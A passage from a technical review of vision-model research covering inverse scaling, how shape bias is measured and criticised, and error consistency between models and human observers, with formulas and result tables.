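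This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. Across whole benchmarks, the largest model in each family was usually the best or close to it. With so many comparisons, some of the 375 cases must be luck. Only 133 pass a conventional significance test, before any correction for the number of tests, and Saxena and colleagues describe these figures as exploratory. It is also not always clear which model is larger. In the case with the biggest gap, a task of reassembling cut-up pictures, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 84% and one with 30 billion scored 60%. But the 30-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it does less computation than the 4-billion-parameter model.

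When Saxena and colleagues kept only models that use all of their parameters, 193 cases of inverse scaling were left. On questions that require combining several views of a scene, Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion one by 22.6 points. Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 answered 95.1% of a set of school questions on particle motion correctly and the 27-billion version answered 51.2%, though the set has only about 40 questions. Thirteen categories showed inverse scaling in at least three of the four families, which would be surprising if each case were an accident of one developer's training. None of the benchmarks involves distribution shift, so the results don't test the linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy. But they show that a larger model can have higher average accuracy and still be worse at a recognisable kind of question. A robustness score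 averaged over thousands of pictures could hide a similar decline.

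## Shape bias: how it is measured and why larger models score higher

Two classifiers with the same accuracy may rely on different features of a picture. One might recognise a cat mainly by its outline and the other mainly by its fur. In an ordinary photograph the outline and the fur belong to the same animal, so accuracy alone doesn't show which feature each classifier relies on. Researchers therefore make pictures in which the shape and the texture belong to different classes, and count how often the classifier picks the shape's class.

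### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) introduced the standard version of this test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car, bottle and oven, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. Animal textures were usually skin or fur, while textures for man-made objects were often many copies of the object side by side. They then used a style-transfer program, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another, to combine the objects and textures into 1,280 new pictures, including one with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

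Geirhos and colleagues had also tested silhouettes and line drawings, and networks did much worse than people on them. But those pictures look so unlike photographs that networks able to use shape might still have failed because the style was unfamiliar. A cue-conflict picture looks more like a photograph and contains both shape and texture cues.

People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, then a burst of visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and told them there was no right answer. For the networks, the researchers converted each ImageNet class to one of the 16 categories, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

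To score the test, researchers leave out the 80 pictures whose shape and texture come from the same category, which leaves 1,200. They then discard every answer that matches neither cue and compute

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $N_{\text{texture}}$ the number that match the texture. Because of the discarding, a model can score high while getting nearly everything wrong. Here are three invented models:

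| | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 10 | 1,100 | 90% |
| Model B | 600 | 400 | 200 | 60% |
| Random guessing | 75 | 75 | 1,050 | 50% |

Model A has a higher shape bias than model B, even though A names the shape in 7.5% of the pictures and B does so in half of them. Random guessing gives a shape bias of 50%, which is higher than most early networks scored.

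### Scores from 2018 to 2023

People had a shape bias of 95.9% in the original experiment. Of four networks trained on ImageNet, VGG-16 scored 17.2%, ResNet-50 22.1%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate, 42.9%.

These scores are probably low because texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested a BagNet, a network that can only use small patches of a picture and can't relate distant parts. With patches 9 pixels wide, it had the correct class among its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet pictures. They also repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. On these pictures the BagNet reached only 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same network trained on the original photographs.

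Training on the repainted pictures lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on the originals brought it back to 76.7%. The experiment changed neither the size of the network nor the number of pictures, so a large rise in shape bias doesn't require scale.

Five years later, without any such repainting, ViT-22B reached a shape bias of 87%, the highest recorded for a vision model at the time. It has 48 layers and more than five times as many parameters as the largest earlier vision transformer of its kind. Its training pictures came from JFT, a Google collection with labels from a hierarchy of 30,000 classes. Djolonga and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ImageNet at three resolutions, with pictures 224, 384 and 560 pixels wide. The 384-pixel version achieved the 87% shape bias.

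The record did not last long. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested models built to generate pictures from text. One of them was Imagen, a diffusion model, which means that it learned to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture $x$ with it, they added noise, asked the model to reconstruct the picture from the caption "A bad photo of a cat", and repeated this for every other category. The answer is the category whose reconstruction comes closest to the original:

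$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_k \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\, w_t \,\| x - \tilde{x}(x_t, k, t) \|^2 \,\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture with an amount $t$ of random noise $\epsilon$ added, $\tilde{x}$ is the reconstruction for category $k$, and the weight $w_t$ makes lightly noised versions count more. The procedure is far too slow for practical use because it needs many reconstructions for every picture.

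Three image generators, Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti, had shape biases of 99%, 93% and 92%, all within the 92% to 99% range of individual people. All three are smaller than ViT-22B and were trained on less data, so the ranking among the highest-scoring models doesn't follow size.

### Size, data, augmentation and resolution

Across many models, shape bias tends to rise with accuracy. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) tested 624 ImageNet models and found a correlation of 0.45, so accuracy accounts for about a fifth of the variation in shape bias. The most accurate model, EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), also had the highest shape bias, at just over 60%. Within model families, the correlation was 0.78 among ResNeXt models, which are relatives of the ResNet, but only 0.22 among vision transformers, where it could easily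 be due to chance.

The evidence that size itself raises shape bias is weak. Djolonga and colleagues compared ViT-22B with published models that had mostly learned from much smaller datasets, so its 87% shape bias could come from size, data or both. Some CLIP models show the opposite trend. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compared two trained on the same 80 million pictures, and the larger one, ViT-L/14, had a shape bias of 54%, against 63% for ViT-B/32. This comparison doesn't isolate size either, because ViT-L/14 cuts pictures into squares 14 pixels wide instead of 32 and may therefore pick up more fine texture.

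High accuracy on unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), pictures doesn't guarantee a high shape bias. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports an OOD accuracy of 78% but a shape bias of only 60% for OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large open CLIP model. Imagen had an OOD accuracy of 71% in Jaini and colleagues' tests.

The kind of pictures in the training data can matter more than their number, as the repainted ImageNet shows. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) also obtained shape-based networks from small datasets, with 0.28 to 1.5 million pictures, by imitating how human sight develops after birth. These results don't rule out an effect of quantity, but they show that a network can become shape-based without a large dataset.

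Augmentation, which alters training pictures at random, also raises shape bias. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, fine-tuned a ResNet and a small vision transformer on ImageNet pictures that they had rotated, blurred, recoloured, partly covered or made noisy. Shape bias rose in both models. They also measured error consistency, which is how often a model and people get the same pictures right or wrong, corrected for chance. It fell for the ResNet and did not change significantly for the transformer. A model's shape bias can therefore rise without its errors becoming more like people's.

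Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise in diffusion training works like an augmentation. Noise hides fine detail such as fur before it hides outlines, so a model that has to see through it might learn to depend on outlines. To test this they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on noisy pictures. They then measured its shape bias on clean pictures and on pictures with the same kind of noise:

| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | OOD accuracy |
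|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 21% | 56% |
| Trained with noise | 57% | 57% |
| Trained and tested with noise | 78% | 43% |

Noise in training raised shape bias by 36 points and left accuracy almost unchanged. Adding noise at test time as well raised it by another 21 points, but the network then misclassified many more images. The experiment can't fully explain the generators' shape bias, since Parti scored 92% and is not a diffusion model.

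Low image resolution may be a simpler explanation for Imagen's shape bias. Jaini and colleagues shrank every test picture to 64 by 64 pixels for Imagen, which leaves about a twelfth of the pixels in a 224 by 224 picture and removes most fine texture. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* argues that this alone can account for Imagen's score, because blurring or shrinking the test pictures also raises OpenCLIP's shape bias without retraining.

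The resolution used in fine-tuning also affects shape bias. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, a ViT-H/14 fine-tuned on ImageNet at 224 pixels had a shape bias of 51%, while one fine-tuned at 336 pixels had 42%, though the second was slightly more accurate on ImageNet. Two other CLIP models lost 6 points each. ViT-22B doesn't fit this pattern, since its record shape bias came at the middle of its three resolutions. Still, large models often use higher-resolution images than small ones, which could hide or even reverse an effect of size.

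### Vision-language models and text prompts

CLIP's shape bias also depends on the captions used to test it. Jaini and colleagues measured 80% with one caption per category and 57% when they averaged over 80 differently worded captions. Averaging raised CLIP's OOD accuracy from 55% to 71%, so here the more accurate classifier had the lower shape bias.

Vision-language models combine an image network, often CLIP, with a language model that answers questions about the picture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed many such models the cue-conflict pictures and asked which of the 16 lettered categories fitted best (*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*). The models' shape biases ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, well above a standard ResNet-50's but well below people's. When the models wrote short captions instead, the average was similar (63.9%, against 61.6% with the list).

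Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that adding language changes how models use visual cues, and that most of their models favour shape more than CLIP does. Their comparison of 11 models with the image networks inside them only partly supports this. The difference in shape bias was statistically significant for four models, two of which scored higher than their image network and two lower. Much of the preference for shape may come from CLIP.

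The language model seems to determine the final answer. In the three models whose probabilities Gavrikov and colleagues could examine, nearly all the probability went to one option. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable answers included both the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. Yet the image network must pass on some information about both cues, because changing the prompt can change which one the answer follows. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found something similar in ordinary ImageNet classifiers, whose later layers contained more information about shape than their answers reflected. A network with a low shape bias may therefore still have detected the shape.

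Gavrikov and colleagues first tried to shift the choice by asking models to identify either the shape or the texture in each picture. Asking for texture usually had the larger effect, while asking for shape often gave about the same result as a neutral question. They then had another language model write new prompts based on the scores of earlier ones. For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, this search moved shape bias between 49% and 72% with little change in accuracy. The search and the final scores used the same pictures, so the range might be narrower on new ones. A larger language model did not make the choice easier to steer.

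People can't fully override their preference for shape either. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to identify the texture and ignore the shape, shape bias fell from 96% to about 70%.

### What the ratio leaves out

Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) object in *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations* that shape bias does not account for how often a model is right. They tested an untrained AlexNet with random parameters. It named the correct shape in 5.75% of pictures, slightly less than the 6.25% expected from guessing among 16 categories. Its shape bias was still 46.6%, more than double that of a trained ResNet-50.

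They propose multiplying shape bias by the share of pictures in which the model names the correct shape, and taking the square root:

$$\text{corrected shape bias} = \sqrt{\text{shape bias} \times \text{shape accuracy}}$$

The untrained AlexNet then scores $\sqrt{0.466 \times 0.0575} \approx 0.16$. Of the invented models above, A drops from 0.90 to 0.26, which puts it below B at 0.55.

In a 2024 comparison of more than 100 trained models, Doshi and colleagues found that none named the correct shape in over 52.5% of the pictures. Where shape bias had risen, a drop in texture answers contributed at least as much as a rise in shape answers. They conclude that models have improved little at recognising shape since AlexNet. The comparison does not cover every later model, but it shows that a rise in shape bias is poor evidence that a model recognises shapes better.

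The pictures are another weak point. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline along with the texture, so an answer counted as "texture" may depend on colour or outline instead. Geirhos and colleagues had already noted that many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in cue-conflict pictures. They then computed how well the answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If people can hardly make out the textures, their near-perfect shape bias may be partly due to the pictures.

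Measured shape bias also depends on which answers the networks are allowed to give. When Kim and colleagues restricted ImageNet-trained networks to the test's categories, the networks named the correct shape in 20% of pictures and the correct texture in 30%, which is a shape bias of 40%. When the same networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they named the correct shape in 4% of the same pictures and the correct texture in 21%, which is a shape bias of 16%.

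### Measuring shape and texture separately

Two newer tests measure how well a model recognises shapes, instead of how often it prefers them. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. Because the pieces are the same, a model has to use their arrangement to identify both animals. The configural shape score is the share of the 72 pairs in which the model identifies both correctly. With nine possible animals, guessing gives a score of about 1%.

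Shape-bias scores varied widely among 86 models, even when their ImageNet accuracy was similar. A B/16 vision transformer trained on labelled images scored 24%. SigLIP, a model of the same size trained to match images with text, scored 78%, as did the much larger EVA-CLIP G/14. Training method appears to have made a large difference, while extra size gave no advantage in this comparison. BagNets scored between 1% and 6%, as expected of networks that can't relate distant parts of an image.

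Training on repainted pictures and adversarial training both raised shape bias a lot but hardly changed the configural shape score. The two measures correlated at 0.64 across all the models. Doshi and colleagues also raised shape bias just by removing the texture from the background of the cue-conflict pictures, without changing the models or the objects' outlines. The configural shape score predicted robustness to noise better than shape bias did, with a correlation of 0.81 against 0.62. However, it covers only nine kinds of animal in generated pictures, and a model could do well on it while still preferring texture when the two cues conflict.

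Kim and colleagues instead measure shape and texture separately, using REFINED-BIAS, a set of 6,000 pictures that each contain only one cue. Ten categories, such as clock and hourglass, test shape, and ten others, such as strawberry and brain coral, test texture. For each picture, the model ranks all of its possible labels. If the correct label comes in place $r$, the model gets $1/r$ points, so first place earns 1 and tenth place earns 0.1. The average over the shape pictures is the model's shape sensitivity, and the average over the texture pictures is its texture sensitivity. Because these are two separate scores rather than a ratio, a model that is poor at both can no longer look good.

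Kim and colleagues also divide the shape and texture sensitivities by their sum to get a preference for each cue. By this measure a standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures, so it no longer appears biased towards texture. However, the new pictures never put the two cues in conflict, and the shape and texture categories are different objects. The result shows that a ResNet-50 can use either cue about equally well on its own, but it may still follow the texture whenever both are present. Kim and colleagues validated the test partly by checking that training methods meant to encourage the use of shape raised the shape score, which assumes that the methods work as intended.

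They then applied both tests to three OpenCLIP models and three DINOv2 models. All six showed a significant preference for shape on REFINED-BIAS, but only four of the six did on the cue-conflict test. Within each family, the models with higher ImageNet accuracy were more sensitive to both texture and shape. If this holds more widely, better models get better at using both cues instead of giving up texture for shape, and a single ratio can't measure that improvement.

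## Error consistency: whether larger models make the mistakes people make

Shape bias measures which cue a model relies on when two cues conflict, but not whether it gets the same pictures wrong as people do. When Tuli and colleagues raised the shape bias of two networks, the networks' errors did not become more like people's. Error consistency measures this similarity directly by comparing two observers, each a person or a model, picture by picture.

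### The formula and its ceiling

The measure comes from Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*. They adapted Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to check how well two raters agree:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement $p_{\text{exp}}$ is what this share would be if their errors were unrelated. For observers with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$,

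$$p_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

A κ of 1 means the two observers fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they agree no more than would be expected by chance. The measure ignores which wrong answer each observer gave, so κ can be 1 even if one observer calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a chair.

Suppose two people each name 80 of 100 pictures correctly, and agree on 80 of the 100. With unrelated errors they would both be right on 64 pictures and both wrong on 4, so the expected agreement is 0.68, and

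$$\kappa = \frac{0.80-0.68}{1-0.68} = 0.375$$

They share 10 errors, compared with the 4 expected by chance. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) consider two observers with equal accuracy. They prove that if one observer copied the other's result on some share of the pictures and answered independently on the rest, κ would equal that share. A κ of 0.375 therefore corresponds to copying on 37.5% of the pictures.

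Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it still depends on accuracy. If a model gets 95% of pictures right and a person gets 72%, the model makes 5 errors per 100 pictures and the person makes 28. Even if the person also gets those 5 wrong, the two disagree on the other 23, so observed agreement can't exceed 0.77. Expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.72 + 0.05 × 0.28 = 0.698, which limits κ to (0.77 − 0.698) / (1 − 0.698), or about 0.24.

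More generally, if the model's error rate $e_m$ is no higher than the person's error rate $e_h$, the ceiling is

$$\kappa_{\max} = \frac{2\,e_m(1-e_h)}{e_m+e_h-2\,e_m e_h}$$

For a person with 72% accuracy, this gives the following limits:

| Model's accuracy | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|
| 72% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.44 |
| 95% | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0 |

A model that never fails scores 0 with any person who sometimes does, because it has no errors to share.

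### Networks that resembled each other more than people

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen convolutional networks, then the standard kind of image network, all trained on ImageNet. On the cue-conflict pictures, κ averaged 0.331 between people and was 0.068 between people and a ResNet-50. It was 0.080 between people and AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012. Part of the gap between the human-human and network-human values is probably a ceiling effect. Shape counts as the correct answer on these pictures, so networks that follow texture are usually marked wrong, and the resulting difference in accuracy between networks and people limits how high κ can be.

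The networks agreed with each other much more than with people. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers, had an error consistency of 0.793 with each other on line drawings. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, had an error consistency of 0.711 with the ResNet-50 on cue-conflict pictures but only 0.066 with people.

Higher ImageNet accuracy was associated with higher error consistency with people on silhouettes and lower consistency on ordinary photographs, but made no difference on cue-conflict images or line drawings. All sixteen networks were trained on the same 1.28 million images, so the experiment could not show the effect of more training data.

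### Fifty-two models and seventeen sets of pictures

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, collected much more human data and tested models trained on up to 940 million pictures. Ninety people gave 85,120 answers in a darkened laboratory. Of the 17 sets of pictures, five contained sketches, outlines, silhouettes, cue-conflict pictures and photographs repainted in the style of paintings, and the other twelve used distortions such as noise, blur, low contrast and rotation. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the person then chose one of 16 categories. Between four and ten people saw the same pictures in each set, so the researchers could compare people with each other as well as with models.

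Of the 52 models, 24 were standard ImageNet networks and the other 28 differed in training method, design or amount of data. For each model, the researchers averaged κ over people, then over the strengths of each distortion, then over the 17 sets. They left out undistorted pictures and distortions so strong that people scored below 20%.

The human averages in the table below come from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, which uses the same benchmark. SWSL and BiT-M are standard network designs trained on larger datasets.

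| Observer | Training pictures | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 56% | 0.208 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101x1 | 14 million | 67% | 0.252 |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 70% | 0.237 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 71% | 0.281 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.169 |
| People | | 72% | 0.43 |

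The best models trained on large datasets matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets. The comparison is with human vision at a glance, and people would probably have done better with more time. Error consistency did not improve as much as accuracy. Noisy Student was by far the most accurate model, yet its errors were hardly more like people's than AlexNet's were.

The average over 17 sets combines two patterns. On sketches, outlines, silhouettes, cue-conflict pictures and blurred pictures, people were more accurate than the models, and a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly. Models trained on large datasets did best on both measures. On the other twelve sets, where models had become more accurate than people, the more accurate models' errors were no more consistent with people's.

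The limit on κ may explain part of this split. The highest possible κ rises as a model's accuracy gets closer to that of people, so improvement raises the limit for a model that is less accurate than people and lowers it for one that is more accurate. Klein and colleagues found that accuracy in this experiment differed more between models and people than among people, so κ was bound to be biased towards pairs of people to some extent.

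The ceiling can't explain everything, however. On sketches, CLIP and the SWSL models, which were trained on large datasets, had higher error consistency with people than with standard networks. Geirhos and colleagues report that they were the first models to do so.

### Separating model size from data

The six BiT-M networks all learned from the same 14 million pictures, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of size. There are three depths, each with a narrower and a wider version. At all three depths, the wider network was less consistent with people:

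| Layers | Narrower network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.240 | 0.228 |
| 101 | 0.252 | 0.204 |
| 152 | 0.243 | 0.233 |

These differences are small, and three pairs are too few to establish a general decline, but there is no evidence here that extra parameters alone make errors more human-like. Depth had no consistent effect either.

The evidence on training data is more favourable but mixed. In a regression over all 52 models, Geirhos and colleagues found that training on more than ImageNet significantly raised error consistency. For example, a standard ResNet-101 scored 0.192, compared with 0.252 for the narrower BiT-M network of the same depth. But a ResNet-50 trained on 940 million pictures scored 0.211, almost the same as the ImageNet version's 0.208. For the vision transformers, pretraining on 14 million pictures raised accuracy but lowered error consistency, from 0.222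 to 0.206 for ViT-L and from 0.223 to 0.209 for the smaller ViT-B.

Geirhos and colleagues also tried to find out why CLIP scored highest. The amount of data was an unlikely explanation, because Noisy Student had learned from a similar number of pictures. Better labels didn't seem to be the reason either, because when the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet relabeled by CLIP, its errors became hardly more like people's. A version of CLIP that used a ResNet-50 instead of a vision transformer did poorly on most of the altered pictures, so training on pictures and captions was not enough alone. CLIP's advantage seemed to depend on a combination of design and training method.

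Their hypothesis about why most networks make similar errors is that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, meaning cues that happen to predict the label in that dataset. If so, changing the pictures should alter a network's errors more than changing its design does. They tested this by comparing a standard ResNet-50 with a VGG-16 trained on the same pictures, and with another ResNet-50 trained on repainted ones:

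| Test pictures | Same pictures, different design | Same design, different pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Repainted photographs | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Outlines | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Cue-conflict pictures | 0.59 | 0.27 |

The prediction held on all five sets, though only barely for silhouettes. This fits Fang and colleagues' results on CLIP, where the kind of training images mattered more than how the model learned from them. It also suggests why a larger network trained on the same images might not make more human-like errors, since it can learn the same shortcuts.

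### Blurring the pictures instead of enlarging the model

Five years later, the largest models' errors were not much closer to people's on this benchmark. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* gives a κ of 0.26 for the 384-pixel version of ViT-22B. The 2021 CLIP ViT-B/32, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters, scored 0.28, as did OpenCLIP ViT-H-14.

The study then blurred the test pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP, without retraining the model. The blur was 2.5 pixels wide on pictures 224 pixels wide. The people's answers still came from the unblurred pictures.

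| Observer | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 87% | 80% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 pixels | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures blurred | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 95% | 73% |
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |

Blurring raised κ from 0.28 to 0.37, leaving a gap to people half as large as that of Imagen, the previous record holder. Shape bias rose from 60% to 96%, the same as people's. Nearly all the other models tested also improved on both measures. OpenCLIP models that cut pictures into smaller squares gained the most, perhaps because they depend more on fine texture. Even stronger blur raised shape bias further but lowered κ.

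The proposed explanation is that the eye's optics and the early stages of visual processing remove fine detail, especially when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds. The ordinary test therefore gives the model a sharper picture than the one that reaches the person's visual cortex. On this account, some of the apparent difference in how people and models recognise objects came from a difference in how much detail they received.

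The researchers chose the blur's width on the same pictures they used for scoring, so the blur may have helped only for that reason. This is a serious concern for the learned filter, which had 12,544 adjustable values, fewer than 12,000 pictures to learn from and no separate test set. As a better control, the researchers built another filter from published measurements of human contrast sensitivity, which is how well people can see patterns of different fineness. That filter raised κ to 0.365 without being fitted to anyone's errors.

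Blurring also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human average. By the formula above, a model with 78% accuracy could still reach a κ as high as 0.84 with a person at 72%, so the difference in average accuracy doesn't explain OpenCLIP's 0.28. Larger accuracy gaps on individual distortions may still have lowered its score.

### The highest possible error consistency

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* also calculates the highest κ that any model could achieve at each level of accuracy. The calculation uses the record of which pictures each person got right, with no real classifier, to search for the list of right and wrong answers that agrees best with all of those people.

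For a fixed number of right answers, the best list is easy to find. Each picture gets a weight that depends mainly on how many people named it correctly, and the best list is right on the pictures with the highest weights. The study repeated this calculation for every possible number of right answers and every distortion strength, then combined the results using the benchmark's averaging rules. The highest possible κ is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. Above that accuracy, the maximum κ falls, approaching zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

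A model can score 0.674 with people even though people score only 0.43 with each other, because it can share more errors with each person than they share with each other. In the earlier example, two people each made 20 errors and shared 10 of them, which gave a κ of 0.375. Suppose a model fails on the 10 shared pictures, on 5 that only the first person got wrong and on 5 that only the second got wrong. It then shares 15 of its 20 errors with each person and has a κ of 0.69 with both.

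Scaling up models and datasets usually raises accuracy. Up to about human accuracy, a model can improve in both accuracy and error consistency at once. Beyond that, the best possible κ falls, so a larger model's errors can become less human-like even if nothing else about it has changed. The OpenCLIP models show a hint of this pattern, as their error consistency tends to be highest when their accuracy is close to people's. However, real models are still well below the frontier, so most of the present gap has other causes.

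A fall in κ at high accuracy is harder to interpret. The study argues that a machine with superhuman accuracy must use features that people don't, so its behaviour should generally diverge from theirs. That may often be true, but κ can't establish it. A person who looks at a picture for ten seconds will make fewer errors than after a 200-millisecond glimpse. If the longer look removed all the errors, κ between the two sets of answers would be zero, even though the same visual system produced both. Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that zero error consistency implies different strategies, but this inference is only safe when the two observers have similar accuracies.

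### How precisely researchers can measure it

Many of the differences between models are too small to trust. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers with a true κ of 0.5 and found that the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 pictures. The estimates are least stable when one observer gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, because a few pictures then determine the result. Each condition in the 2021 benchmark has only 160 to 640 pictures, although averaging over many conditions makes the final score more precise.

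They then reanalysed the 2021 human and model answers with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the recorded answers and recalculates every score. The gap between people and machines remained. But every model's confidence interval overlapped with that of the next model in the ranking, so the order of close neighbours is not stable. The broad ordering is fairly stable, because the original ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the resampled ones, which means that about 94% of pairs of models kept their order.

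On Brain-Score, a widely used ranking of models by their resemblance to the brain, they found that any of the top ten models except the leader could have been second best. The difference between 0.26 for ViT-22B and 0.28 for OpenCLIP should be read with similar caution. It isn't a good reason to call ViT-22B less human-like, and there is no evidence in it that the model's 22 billion parameters helped.

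Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer and accuracies around 75%, and no higher than 90%. When comparing several models of different accuracy with people, they suggest choosing pictures that people get right half the time. Under their copying model, κ then equals the share of answers copied from people, whatever the model's accuracy. This would make comparisons between small and large models fairer, since a larger model would no longer get a lower κ just for being more accurate.

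The gap also remains on newer test images. On LAION-C, which uses six artificial distortions, Li and colleagues measured κ values between 0.15 and 0.45, depending on the model.

### Comparing models at matched levels of difficulty

Averages over many distortions can mix easy pictures with ones that nobody can recognise. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore reanalysed the 2021 human data according to how hard each distortion was for people. They converted accuracies $a$ to $\ln(a/(1-a))$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and defined the difficulty score

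$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{d}-\bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

Here $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are people's mean converted accuracies on distorted and undistorted pictures, and $s_{ud}$ is the spread of the undistorted values. A more negative score means a harder distortion. Xu and colleagues used a statistical clustering method to divide the conditions into four groups: nearly undistorted, moderately hard, very hard and unrecognisable. People performed at chance in the last group, so it was excluded from the model comparison.

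They tested 31 models on 14 of the 17 sets. Besides κ, they measured how often a model and a person gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They averaged the two measures and divided the result by the agreement among people, so a score of 1 would mean a model agrees with people as much as people agree with each other.

Vision-language models, mostly versions of CLIP, were the most consistently human-like. On moderately hard pictures, convolutional networks agreed with people better than vision transformers did. On very hard pictures, vision transformers agreed with people about as well as vision-language models did, while the κ of convolutional networks fell almost to zero under blur and noise. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with one another.

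This reversal makes it risky to use a single average to decide which kind of model is more human-like. The reversal doesn't show an effect of scale, because Xu and colleagues grouped the models by family instead of size. The CLIP models also had far more training data than the convolutional networks, so the comparison can't separate the effects of data and design. Although the pictures were equally hard for people, the models' accuracies differed. Vision transformers often had high accuracy on the easier pictures, which may have lowered their κ there because of the ceiling.

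### Similarity judgements, visual strategies and neural responses

Since κ necessarily falls as errors disappear, researchers also need measures that don't depend on errors. One approach is to show people three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. A model's choice follows from the distances between the vectors it assigns to the pictures. Muttenthaler and colleagues found in *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) that model size and architecture had essentially no effect on agreement with people, while training data and training objective mattered much more. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, they improved agreement by fine-tuning models to match human-like similarity judgements, which doesn't require a larger model.

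In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel and colleagues (2022) compared the parts of a picture that matter most to people with those that matter most to 84 networks. The more accurate networks matched people less closely. The researchers also devised a training method that improved both accuracy and agreement with people, so the trade-off can be avoided.

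Comparisons with the brain show a similar change in trend. Early work found that networks with better recognition accuracy also predicted neural activity in the visual cortex better. In 2023, Linsley and colleagues reported that newer networks predicted responses in the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in object recognition, less well as their ImageNet accuracy rose. In 2025 they wrote that networks' alignment with primate vision was levelling off, and in some cases worsening, as accuracy reached or passed the human level. The ceiling on κ can't explain any of these trends, because none of the three measures counts shared errors. But the more accurate networks also differ in design and training, so the results on visual strategy and neural responses don't isolate the effect of size.

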